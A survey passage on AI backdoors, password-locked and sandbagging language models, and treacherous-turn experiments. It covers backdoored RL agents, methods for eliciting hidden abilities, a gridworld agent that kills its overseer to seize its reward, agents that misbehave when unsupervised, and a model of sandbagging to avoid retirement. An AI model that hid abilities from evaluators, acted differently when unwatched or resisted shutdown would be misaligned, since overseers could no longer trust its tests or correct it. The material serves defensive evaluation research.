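Most recent progress concerns agents that take one chosen action. An agent needs a whole policy to lose a contest against a moving opponent, and the clearest example is still Wang and colleagues' 2021 work. Defence researchers continue to test against it. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) trains its test agents in the same way, and *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) defines a backdoored agent by the same division into a winning and a failing policy.

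Wang and colleagues used four simulated two-player games. Two are versions of Run to Goal, one with four-legged "ants" and one with two-legged "humans". The players face each other and each tries to reach a finish line first. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and there are no ties. In Sumo, a player wins by touching the opponent and still being on its feet after the opponent falls. If a player falls before any contact, the game is a tie.

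They first trained a policy to lose. They fixed the opponent's policy and used PPO to maximise

Σ γᵗ(c − rₜ)

where rₜ is the game's ordinary reward and c is a negative constant. The minus sign before rₜ turns a good move into a bad one, and c charges the agent for every step that the game continues. The charge matters because the final agent must lose before its memory of a brief trigger fades.

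Agents trained to lose failed in 12% to 51% fewer steps than agents that did nothing. Doing nothing can delay a loss because, for example, a motionless ant in Run to Goal blocks its opponent's path and makes it walk around. The difference was largest in the human version of Run to Goal, where the trained agents failed after 54 steps on average and the inactive ones after 110.

Wang and colleagues then joined the losing policy to a winning one with the hard-coded branch described earlier. They recorded the combined agent's games against an opponent that sometimes showed the trigger, and trained an LSTM to predict the agent's action at each step. This is imitation learning, in which a network copies demonstrations without receiving reward from the game. The recorded observations omitted the variable that the branch used to track whether the trigger had appeared, so the LSTM had to infer this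 from the opponent's movements.

Imitation has the same mixed objective as before, with copying error in place of return:

(1 − p) × error on normal games + p × error on triggered games

This method avoids the dawdling-agent problem because the branch supplies the correct action for every step and no bonus from triggered steps can affect normal ones. However, the trainer needs two trained policies and full control of the training, which an attacker who can only alter rewards lacks.

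The table below gives the results for each game. Its last column, added here for comparison, counts a win as 1 point and a tie as half a point.

| Game | Win / tie / loss without trigger | Win / tie / loss with trigger | Fall in wins (points) | Average score, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 49.9% / 5.1% / 45.0% | 23.8% / 2.4% / 73.8% | 26.1 | 0.52 → 0.25 |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 47.1% / 0.7% / 52.2% | 9.9% / 69.3% / 20.8% | 37.2 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
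| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | 49.9% / 0.0% / 50.1% | 17.0% / 0.0% / 83.0% | 32.9 | 0.50 → 0.17 |
| Sumo (Humans) | 28.1% / 42.2% / 29.7% | 10.9% / 54.7% / 34.4% | 17.2 | 0.49 → 0.38 |

These drops of 17 to 37 percentage points eliminate between half and four fifths of the agents' usual wins.

The win rate fell most in Run to Goal (Humans), but this result is also the least convincing. The triggered agent rarely won, but it also lost less often, 20.8% of the time instead of 52.2%, because ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. Its average score hardly changed. Wang and colleagues write that the failing rate rose by between 4% and 33%, which is true of the other three games but not of this one. This agent would serve an attacker who only needs to stop it winning, but not one who needs its opponent to win.

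The ties also suggest that the network copied the losing policy badly. The original policy failed in 54 steps on average, so a faithful copy should have lost most of its triggered games. The network may have learned to stop playing well without learning to lose, though Wang and colleagues do not investigate this.

Normal play was preserved better, with win rates within about one percentage point of a normal agent's in three games. In Sumo, the agent won 28.1% of its untriggered games and a normal agent won 35.5%, so the switch may have reduced its skill. The comparison also lacks a control that Kiourti and colleagues would have required, in which a normal agent faces an opponent showing the trigger. The normal agents played only each other, so the trigger itself could have affected the outcome. The trigger was standing still, which would usually help the other side, but the blocking ant shows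 that it does not always do so.

The share of triggered games mattered a great deal. In Run to Goal (Ants), the agent's win rate fell steadily as Wang and colleagues raised this share:

| Share of triggered games in training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.2% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 40.7% | 57.8% |
| 30% | 32.6% | 66.1% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 70.6% |

In an ideal split, every row would be the same. At 10%, the agent barely learned to switch, while the Atari agents learned to switch from 0.025% of frames. The ant has to recognise a movement, remember it and then control eight joints so that it loses, which presumably takes far more examples than learning to press a button.

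### Retraining on normal games

A user who suspects a backdoor might try to remove it with more training. Wang and colleagues tested this by generating 1,000 normal games for each environment, training the backdoored agents on them for 200 passes, and then showing the agents the trigger again.

| Game | Wins with trigger, before | Wins with trigger, after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 23.8% | 39.0% | +15.2 |
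| Run to Goal (Humans) | 9.9% | 5.0% | −4.9 |
| You Shall Not Pass (Humans) | 17.0% | 23.8% | +6.8 |
| Sumo (Humans) | 10.9% | 22.5% | +11.6 |

Retraining restored about two thirds of the wins lost to the trigger in Sumo, somewhat over half in Run to Goal (Ants) and about a fifth in You Shall Not Pass. In Run to Goal (Humans), it made the results slightly worse, which Wang and colleagues attributed to overfitting, meaning the network had learned the particular games in the new data too closely. Training for another 500 passes changed the win rates by no more than about 1%.

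The mixed objective explains why this kind of retraining is weak. Normal games set p to 0, so the triggered half of the policy no longer affects the score and can improve only indirectly, through weights it shares with the other half. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that normal games strengthen the winning policy but seldom contain the trigger, so the agent never fully forgets how to lose.

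## How is a language model's ability locked behind a password?

Retraining did little to fix the backdoored wrestling agents because normal games exercise only the behavior that already works. A password-locked language model, by contrast, answers badly whenever the password is absent, so an evaluator who retrains it without the password is training the poor behavior directly. The weights also already contain the hidden ability, so retraining removes many of these locks easily, though some resist it much better than others.

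### Why build a model with a hidden ability?

A poor test score cannot show that a model lacks an ability, so evaluators need to know how reliably their elicitation methods bring out hidden abilities. Real examples would help, but Greenblatt and colleagues point out that researchers know of only a few. One is a 2022 finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

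A password lock supplies a case in which the hidden ability certainly exists. Researchers test the model with the password to find its ceiling and without the password to find its floor. They then try an elicitation method that does not use the password and measure how much of the gap it closes:

recovery = (accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with password − locked accuracy)

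One of Greenblatt and colleagues' models solved about 45% of math problems with the password and 3% without it. A method that raised accuracy without the password to 40% would recover 37 of the 42 missing percentage points, or 88%.

*Password-locked models*, a post setting out the idea, argued that a password-locked model would look much weaker than it is when prompted, and sometimes when trained with reinforcement learning, but could not keep looking weak when trained with supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce example answers, often called demonstrations. Most later results fit these claims, but the one about supervised fine-tuning now looks too strong.

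### Training the lock

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of weights.

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weak model it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B |
| Math (the MATH benchmark) | 12,500 | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining a mistake in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B |
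| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia-7B |

They divided each set of problems into four parts: 10% for preparing the weak model, 40% for training the lock, 30% for trying to unlock the model, and 20% for the final test. The locked model therefore could not do well on the unlocking or test problems by recalling answers from the locking stage.

The researchers first trained the weak model to imitate the strong model's answers, because a model like Pythia-1B often makes no real attempt at a problem without this training. It then attempted math problems but nearly always got them wrong.

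For each locking problem, they collected one answer from the weak model and one from the strong model. In math, the strong answers came from the DeepSeek model itself, so that it would keep its original level of performance. For code, they first improved the strong model with answers from GPT-4 to make the hidden ability as high as possible. They then trained a copy of the original model to reproduce both kinds of answer. Prompts paired with a strong answer had the password before and after the problem, while those paired with a weak answer had no password or a wrong one. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The training objective was the same mixed imitation used for the wrestlers, with equal shares of the two kinds of prompt.

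Greenblatt and colleagues included a wrong password, such as a string of chess moves or a remark about swordfish, in 80% of the weak prompts. Without these, the model could have learned to treat any odd sentence as the password. On math, the trained model showed its full ability only when given the password or something very close to it. Paraphrases, worked examples in the prompt and two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's training) all failed to unlock it.

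The lock also spread to subjects missing from the problems used to train it. *AI Sandbagging* (2025) reports a similar result, in which a lock trained on synthetic questions carried over to WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The paper's models could also aim for a chosen score, but attempts to make one imitate a weaker model had only mediocre success. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) chose imitation because a lock on one task might show up as a gap between scores on two similar tests, while a generally weak model looks consistent.

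### Unlocking with a few good answers

Greenblatt and colleagues first tried to unlock their models by supervised fine-tuning on good answers to prompts without the password. For code and math, the good answers came from GPT-4. One answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 answers were not much better than four. When they had only one answer, they trained the model on it at least 256 times.

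Training on one worked solution cannot teach a model mathematics. The model can already both solve problems well and imitate a bad solver, and the training seems mainly to change which it does by default.

Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution carries more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise. One letter out of four carries at most two bits, and a model can memorise a handful of letters without changing how it answers anything else.

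The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama, possibly because its mistakes were too hard to copy completely, but they often stayed far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this shortfall weakens the conclusions of safety tests like Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, even good reference answers left a large gap. Answers from the strong policy itself closed it, so examples help more when the model can easily imitate them.

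In two of the four tasks, training on a few bad answers from the weak model also raised accuracy slightly, which is odd because the lock had taught the model to give exactly this kind of answer. Greenblatt and colleagues found a robust remedy only for MMLU. The gain in accuracy was too small to explain their main results, but it suggests that some of these locks are fairly fragile.

### Abilities under other passwords

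An evaluator will rarely have good examples of every skill, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on examples from one domain and tested them on others. Algebra examples were as effective at unlocking geometry as a mixture of examples from all the math domains. In a model locked on both code and math, examples of either one helped unlock the other. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent.

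The researchers tested whether these results came from using a shared password, which would give the model one switch for everything. They gave each domain its own password and trained the model to stay weak when it saw a password from the wrong domain. Examples from one domain still unlocked the others about as well as before. They think correct answers in general are more salient to the model than correct answers in a particular domain, such as biology. If the same holds for dangerous skills, an evaluator could reveal one without writing examples of it.

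Some of the separate locks worked poorly, however. When each difficulty level in math had its own password, the model solved 31% of problems without any password, compared with 4% when a single password locked every level. It presumably could not tell the levels apart, so unlocking them together proves little. Separate passwords for algebra, geometry and numbers give better evidence, because the model then solved only 3% of problems without a password.

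### Learning from scores alone

Sometimes an evaluator can judge an answer but not write one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In expert iteration, the locked model writes 640 answers, they train it on the best 64, and the cycle repeats 50 times. In iterated DPO, the model writes two answers to each problem and learns to prefer the better one. They also tried PPO but had difficulty getting it to work.

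Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B. They did worse on math, where Pythia-1B is very weak. They failed when the locked model output random tokens instead of imitating a weak language model.

Scores can only strengthen good answers that the model happens to produce. If each answer has a probability q of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries is

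1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The table applies this to one round of expert iteration (640 tries) and to all 50 rounds (32,000 tries), assuming q has not yet improved.

| Chance that an answer is right (q) | At least one in 640 | At least one in 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 47% | Almost certain |
| 0.001% | 0.6% | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In practice, a model that writes random tokens belongs in the bottom row. If it picked each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 32,000, it would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10²² tries.

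The math result is less obvious, because a model that is right 3% of the time should produce about 19 correct answers in a round of 640. But expert iteration keeps 64 answers however many are correct, so about 45 of them would be wrong and the model would train mostly on its own mistakes. Iterated DPO skips pairs in which both answers get the same score, so at 3% it would train on only about 64 of 1,100 pairs. The correct answers would also come mainly from easy problems, and q could be close to zero on the hard ones.

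Demonstrations avoid this difficulty because the good answers come from outside the model. Supervised fine-tuning unlocked even the models that wrote random tokens, although it needed slightly more examples.

The two approaches also work well in sequence. Greenblatt and colleagues took a math model that imitated Pythia-1B, trained it on 16 answers from a model of intermediate strength, and then applied reinforcement learning. The short first stage helped a lot, presumably by raising q. If q rises from 0.001% to 1%, the model needs an average of 100 tries to produce a correct answer instead of 100,000. They advise stopping the first stage earlier than the model's accuracy would suggest, because longer training may make the model imitate mediocre answers too closely and leave less variety in its answers for reinforcement learning to use.

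Ryd and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) lists it among current elicitation methods and describes it as fine-tuning on weak demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. It suits the case that most worried Greenblatt and colleagues, in which a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human who could write examples for it. People would need to supply only mediocre answers and a reliable way to score better ones, though for some skills the scoring may be harder to provide than the answers.

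### Locks that scramble the model's internal state

Tan and colleagues compared three ways to train a lock other than imitating a weaker model. They tested the locks on multiple-choice science questions, using three models with seven or eight billion weights and five training runs per model for each lock. The table gives the range across each lock's 15 runs.

| Lock | When the model is weak | Accuracy when strong | Accuracy when weak |
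|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to choose wrong answers | Password absent | 83–98% | 0–4% |
| Circuit-broken | Password absent | 59–98% | 20–33% |
| Trained with GRPO | Test cue present | 80–97% | 0–27% |

A careful tester would detect the fine-tuned lock. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so a model that scores 2% must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. The circuit-broken models, by contrast, scored about the same as guessing.

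Hofstätter and colleagues introduced circuit-broken locks in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), adapting a method meant to make models safer. Tan and colleagues' version starts with an ordinary password lock and keeps a frozen copy for comparison. As a model reads a prompt, each layer holds a list of numbers for every token, called the internal state, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. A second round of training turns the middle-layer arrows for prompts without the password until they are at right angles to those in the frozen copy or point the opposite way, while holding the arrows for prompts with the password in place.

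An ordinary lock can leave most of the model's internal work intact and change only the final choice of answer. Circuit breaking was meant to make the ability harder to elicit by disrupting that work. If the disruption is too weak, the lock stays much as it was, but if it is too strong, it damages the model even with the password. In two of Tan and colleagues' runs, accuracy with the password fell to 59% and 67%.

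Hofstätter and colleagues tested several elicitation methods on both kinds of lock. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both reveal hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later tested these models and got a less reassuring result in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They used two Mistral models, a base version and one trained to follow instructions, each with both kinds of lock. The table gives accuracy after each method.

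| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training a few added weights | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Fine-tuning all the weights did badly at unlocking the models with plain password locks, even though five examples in the prompt had largely unlocked them. It worked well on the circuit-broken base model, where the five examples had done little. Results for the password-locked base model varied widely between training runs (standard deviation of 17 points).

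Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations for multiple-choice questions, but the bottom row of the table shows that a smaller set can be enough. Using the same number of demonstrations as in ordinary fine-tuning, Niyigaba and colleagues froze the original model and trained only a small set of extra weights, attached to attention heads they had picked out in advance. (Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another.) This raised both password-locked models to about 52%, so ordinary fine-tuning had made poor use of the demonstrations. An evaluator who saw only the 17.8% might well have concluded that the model had no hidden ability.

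### Locks trained by reward

GRPO can install a lock without any example answers. In Tan and colleagues' version, some questions come with a notice that the model is taking a test. When the notice is absent, the model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and when it is present, the model earns 1 for a wrong answer. The model gives six answers to each question, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the six.

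Suppose the notice is present and two of the six answers are wrong. The average reward is 1/3, so each wrong answer has an advantage of +2/3 and becomes more likely, while each correct answer has an advantage of −1/3 and becomes less likely. Tan and colleagues trained the model on six wordings of the notice and tested it on a seventh, so it could not succeed by memorising one phrase.

Unlike a password-locked model, this one is strong by default, so an ordinary test finds the ability unless it looks like a test.

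The weak behaviour was often crude. In 10 of the 15 runs, the model responded to the notice by giving the same letter for every question. Always answering "A" is wrong about three quarters of the time, so it gets an average reward of about 0.75, whereas deliberately choosing a wrong answer every time would get 1. GRPO's arithmetic suggests why training might stop there. When all six answers to a question are the same, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model picks one letter 99.9% of the time, a group of six contains a different letter only 0.6% of the time, by the same formula as before. Tan and colleagues encouraged more variety during training, but evidently not always enough. An evaluator who tried to unlock such a model by using GRPO to reward correct answers could run into the same problem.

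Le and colleagues got a clearer result with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It answered 85% of questions correctly without the notice but only 4%, far below chance, with a reworded notice.

### How realistic is a trained lock?

Greenblatt and colleagues are cautious about using a locked model as a stand-in for one that underperforms for reasons of its own. A password lock can depend on one simple condition, while a model with its own reasons might respond to much more of its situation. The locked model's strong behaviour is also unusually easy to find, because the model has just been trained on it. Its weak behaviour comes from a model trained to imitate good answers, so it sometimes succeeds and gives reinforcement learning something to reward.

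The occasional successes may be the most important difference between a password-locked model and one that deliberately hides an ability. A password-locked model has no goal of staying locked, so its accidental successes can accumulate. A model that did have that goal, and recognised that rewards were shaping it, could avoid good answers throughout training and keep q near zero. Reinforcement learning would then fail however large the hidden ability was.

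Supervised fine-tuning is less exposed to this problem because it makes the tokens of a good answer more likely whatever answer the model would have chosen, so it does not rely on the model to try. This is the best argument for taking the experiments seriously. Greenblatt and colleagues also think their results tell us more about deliberate sandbagging than about accidental failures of elicitation. A good answer that a model withholds is probably easy to elicit, much as it is in a locked model, whereas an ability that a prompt misses by accident may be harder to elicit.

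Another worry is that fine-tuning may change behaviour only superficially, so further fine-tuning can easily reverse it. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models with 18 million weights on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers. Some learned the task normally and were locked afterwards, while others learned the task and the lock together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the total was still small. This makes the worry less serious, although modern models are far larger.

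GRPO locks are less artificial in a different way, because nobody supplies the weak answers. Le and colleagues consider them arguably more natural than password locks, and found that the same kind of edit to a model's internal state could reverse both. But the trainer still chose to reward wrong answers, so these models show how rewards can produce a lock, not that a model would adopt one for its own ends.

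Failure to elicit the ability is therefore more informative than success. If a method cannot recover an ability from a model that has no incentive to hide it, an evaluator has little reason to trust the method on a model that does. Success is encouraging, but it could be because the strong behaviour was easy to find. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest making the test harder by hiding an ability that the original model shows only occasionally, or one that emerges from several simpler skills without direct training. They also suggest instructing the strong model to act incompetent and using its answers as the weak ones, instead of taking them from a smaller model.

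## Can a switch form when nobody trains it in?

In every backdoor and password lock described so far, a trainer picked the trigger and taught the agent both behaviours. An agent might also learn to switch from its ordinary reward, if the behaviour that earns the most reward depends on the conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most worrying version in 2014 and called it the treacherous turn. In this scenario, an AI cooperates with people while it is weak, because they could shut it down, and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough to stop them. The trigger is the agent's own gain in power, so no trainer has to choose one.

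Ordinary training does produce simple switches, sometimes very easily. Researchers have had much more trouble getting a neural network to learn a treacherous turn.

### Link and the shopkeeper

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, turned Bostrom's idea into a toy world with characters from the Legend of Zelda video games. An agent, Link, wants hearts. A shopkeeper wants Link to collect rupees (the games' currency) and drop them in a pot, and gives him hearts from a machine in return. Link would get more hearts by running the machine himself. This would be wireheading, which means taking control of one's own reward signal. To prevent it, the shopkeeper stays with the machine behind blocks of ice and keeps a kill switch that also gives Link a large penalty.

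The world contains a bow that can break ice and kill the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper has a reason to let Link pick it up, because some of the rupees are behind ice. Link's best option is to collect rupees until it has the bow, which lets it kill the shopkeeper and take over the machine. The shopkeeper could prevent this with a simple rule, such as shutting Link down whenever it brings the bow within range, but in a more complicated world might not know that Link has the bow.

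Michaël Trazzi built a working version in 2018, on a six-by-four grid with episodes of 200 steps. Link has a bow from the start. For the first 100 steps, a shot at the shopkeeper succeeds half the time, and a failed shot brings a penalty equal to the value of 10 hearts. Trying to use the machine while the shopkeeper is alive brings a penalty of 100. After 100 steps the bow becomes a "bow of light", which always kills.

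Trazzi used tabular Q-learning, which needs no neural network and keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each situation. The agent learned the turn, collecting rupees for 100 steps before killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. However, Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues point out in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that it had memorised one exact sequence of actions. This was enough because every episode started from the same layout, but the agent fails completely if Link starts on a different square.

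Q-learning also works by trial and error, so the agent could practise killing the shopkeeper in many episodes before settling on the turn. Bostrom's AI would have to work out in advance that the turn would benefit it, because people who saw a failed attempt would presumably shut it down.

### Why PPO did not learn the turn

Ashcraft and colleagues wanted a neural network to learn a more general form of the turn, so they randomised the positions of Link, the rupee and its ice, the pot and the heart. They also changed the rewards so that an agent with the bow of light would always get more reward from the machine than from rupees, which made the turn the best policy in every layout.

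Agents trained with PPO never learned the switch. Even the rupee task alone was hard to learn, and Ashcraft and colleagues think that an agent stops exploring once it has mastered that task, so it never discovers that the bow of light makes something better possible.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the turn requires five particular actions in a row, and an agent that has settled into collecting rupees takes each with 1% probability. It would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts (0.01⁵), or about once in 100 million episodes if each episode gave it 100 chances. An agent that still chose at random among five actions would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts.

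Ashcraft and colleagues list other possible reasons why neural networks struggled in Trazzi's original world. The layout never varied, the rewards covered a very wide range, the small penalty on every step may have outweighed other rewards, and the important events were rare. They did not test these causes separately. Lack of variety cannot be the whole explanation, since PPO still failed after they randomised the layout.

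But the network could hold both behaviours. Ashcraft and colleagues showed this by treating the bow of light as a backdoor trigger and training the network on eight copies of the world in parallel. In four normal copies, Link never got the bow and earned reward only for the rupee task. In four triggered copies, he had it from the start and earned reward only for killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. The agent could not get stuck on the rupee task, because that task earned no reward in half of the copies.

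In a constrained variant, Link started only in positions where the machine would yield more reward than rupees. Another network learned by imitating a scripted player. The researchers tested each agent for 100 episodes without the bow of light, 100 with it throughout, and 100 in which it arrived partway through. The table shows success rates, with average total reward in brackets.

| Agent | No bow of light | Bow of light throughout | Bow of light arrives mid-episode |
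|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, four normal and four triggered copies | 100% (14.2) | 100% (24.2) | 88% (15.5) |
| PPO, constrained starting positions | 100% (15.1) | 97% (42.6) | 75% (20.4) |
| Imitation of the scripted player | 100% (17.3) | 98% (39.4) | 89% (23.9) |
| Scripted player | 100% (18.0) | 100% (42.6) | 100% (28.9) |

An episode counted as a success if Link shot at the shopkeeper when it had the bow of light and not otherwise. This is a poor measure of how well Link played. When it had the bow throughout, the first PPO agent shot at the shopkeeper every time but earned only 57% of the scripted player's reward.

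Only the last column involves a switch partway through an episode, and all three trained agents did worst there. If the bow arrives halfway through, an agent that switches cleanly should earn about the average of its rewards in the other two settings. The scripted player earned 95% of that average, the first PPO agent 81% and the constrained one 71%. Both PPO agents had trained only on episodes that were normal or triggered from beginning to end, so they had never encountered a change in the middle.

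Ashcraft and colleagues do not call this behaviour a true treacherous turn, because they trained it in. Their work was part of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), likewise says that no treacherous turn arose naturally from deep reinforcement learning in the environments the team explored, although data poisoning and imitation easily produced similar behaviour. The two accounts share authors, so the report is not independent confirmation. The negative result also covers only a few small environments. A method that explored more persistently than PPO might well find the turn, since it was the most rewarding policy available.

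### The absent supervisor

In a simpler world, ordinary reward is enough to produce a switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an environment called Absent Supervisor, where an agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The shortest route crosses a yellow tile. The agent loses 30 for stepping on the tile if a supervisor is present, but there is no penalty if the supervisor is absent, and the agent can see which is the case. The designers want it to take the long route either way, but it earns more by taking the short one when the supervisor is absent.

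Ashcraft and colleagues report that they had the same trouble in this environment as in the shopkeeper's world and solved it with a backdoor method. They made the supervisor present in each episode with a probability of 0.5. The trained agents took the long route when the supervisor was present and the shortcut when it was absent, with 100% accuracy.

But a probability of 0.5 is the environment's original setting. Leike and colleagues chose it so that agents would experience episodes with and without the supervisor, and they had already reported the same switch in 2017. They trained agents on the environment's own reward with two standard deep learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent.

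It is slightly unclear how Ashcraft and colleagues assigned reward. In their conclusion they say they modified the reward in both worlds, but when describing this experiment they mention only the supervisor's probability. No change was necessary, since the original reward already favours the switch. If the long route takes d extra steps, the shortcut saves d points but loses 30 when the supervisor is present. For any d between 0 and 30, an agent that can see the supervisor gets the highest return by taking the long route when the supervisor is present and the shortcut otherwise.

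The agent's switch is better described as ordinary reward maximisation than as a trained-in backdoor, since the agent did what the task's reward favoured throughout. Leike and colleagues left a gap in the reward on purpose, to show what agents would do with it, but a careless designer could leave the same gap by accident. In that case, looking for a saboteur would be pointless because the fault is in the reward.

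Leike and colleagues suggest penalising an agent for letting its actions depend on the supervisor's presence, or using random inspections to make it behave as though someone were always watching. The inspections need not be frequent if the agent cannot tell when they happen. If the supervisor is present with probability p, the shortcut incurs an average penalty of 30p and saves d, the number of steps in the detour. With a four-step detour, the long route is better whenever p is above 4/30, or about 13%.

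The contrast with the shopkeeper's world fits the exploration account. An agent can discover the shortcut by changing its route only slightly, and it earns a reward for doing so in half of its episodes. Killing the shopkeeper and using the machine takes a longer series of steps, and in Trazzi's version an early attempt is likely to bring a heavy penalty.

An agent trained only under supervision would be closer to Bostrom's case. It would never have been rewarded or penalised for what it did without the supervisor, so its behaviour once the supervisor left would depend on how it generalised from training.

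### Accidental triggers in language models

Language models can generalise in ways that create a switch nobody intended. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy was to mix the bad training data with plenty of harmless data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model trained this way could still misbehave, but only when a trigger was present.

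In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Fish recipes, which made up 20% of the data, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but it gave some when the researchers added a reference to the sea or fish. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, the model gave a misaligned answer 4.3% of the time.

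Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations made the effect larger. Even when code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. That rate was still 22.3% when code made up only 20% of the mixture, and some misalignment appeared with as little as 5% code.

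Training on harmless conversations afterwards did not reliably help either. After 10,000 of them, models could still pass the standard questions but misbehave when a prompt resembled the code data. The conversations may rarely have contained the trigger, as with the games used to retrain Wang and colleagues' wrestlers. Dubiński and colleagues also tried training with a system prompt that presented the bad behaviour as acceptable. Prompts of a similar form then became triggers, even when they meant the opposite.

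These switches were only partly accidental. The researchers arranged the recipe data so that fish perfectly predicted poison. But they did not train the model to give bad advice about fishing trips or maritime careers. The model extended a narrow pattern to new topics and worse behaviour. A developer who lets a small batch of bad examples into a large training set could create a similar switch without knowing that the trigger exists.

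Something similar happens outside language models. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that form when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit these shortcuts just like a planted trigger.

### When is it best to underperform?

A reward can also favour switching between strong and weak performance. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, model an agent that takes a series of tests for dangerous abilities. Its reward for each answer equals its score, so it would normally try to score well. But if its total score reaches a limit, the testers retire it, and it loses the reward it has earned and any it could have earned later. If it stays below the limit until the tests end, they release it, and it can act freely for T′ more steps.

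On the last question, let h be the agent's total so far, and let μ be its average reward per step once it is free to do its best. For each possible action a, let s(a) be the probability that the total stays below the limit, and let w(a) be the average score added, counting zero if the agent crosses it. The value of the action is then

value(a) = w(a) + s(a) × T′μ − (1 − s(a)) × h

The last term is the reward already earned, which the agent forfeits if the testers retire it. Comparing a strong action S with a weak action W, underperforming is better when

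(s(W) − s(S)) × (h + T′μ) > w(S) − w(W)

The left side is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what the agent would lose if retired. The right side is the score the agent gives up by answering badly. Dyer and colleagues prove a sufficient condition of the same form for earlier questions, where the agent must consider its chance of surviving the rest of the test.

In their experiments, the strongest action averages 78.4 points and scores the maximum of 90 three quarters of the time. The weakest averages 2.4 points and scores zero 95% of the time. For example, suppose the limit is 200, one question remains, and release would bring 100 free steps, worth 7,840 points.

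| Total so far | Chance that the strongest action crosses the limit | Value of the strongest action | Value of the weakest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 7,918 | 7,842 |
| 120 | 75% | 1,881 | 7,762 |
| 150 | 90% | 650 | 7,601 |

At 100 points, no answer can reach the limit, so the agent does its best. At 120, it should answer as badly as it can. At 150, it should do the same even if release brought no free steps, because the strongest action would probably lose it those points.

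On a 50-question test with a limit of 200, the optimal agent soon settles mostly on the weakest action. With a limit of 1,000, it first answers about five to ten questions as well as it can, which reveals that it is sandbagging. Dyer and colleagues built a statistical test that uses only the scores. With a limit of 500, it distinguished the sandbagging agent almost perfectly from one that always chose the weakest action, but with a limit of 100 and 100 free steps after release, it was almost useless. A stricter limit therefore makes sandbagging harder to detect, at least if the agent knows the limit, and the researchers suggest keeping agents from learning how strict a test is.

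Dyer and colleagues calculated these policies from the full rules of the test rather than training an agent to discover them. PPO's failure in the shopkeeper's world shows that an agent can miss a policy with a much higher reward. But a language model may not need trial and error if its prompt describes the rules.

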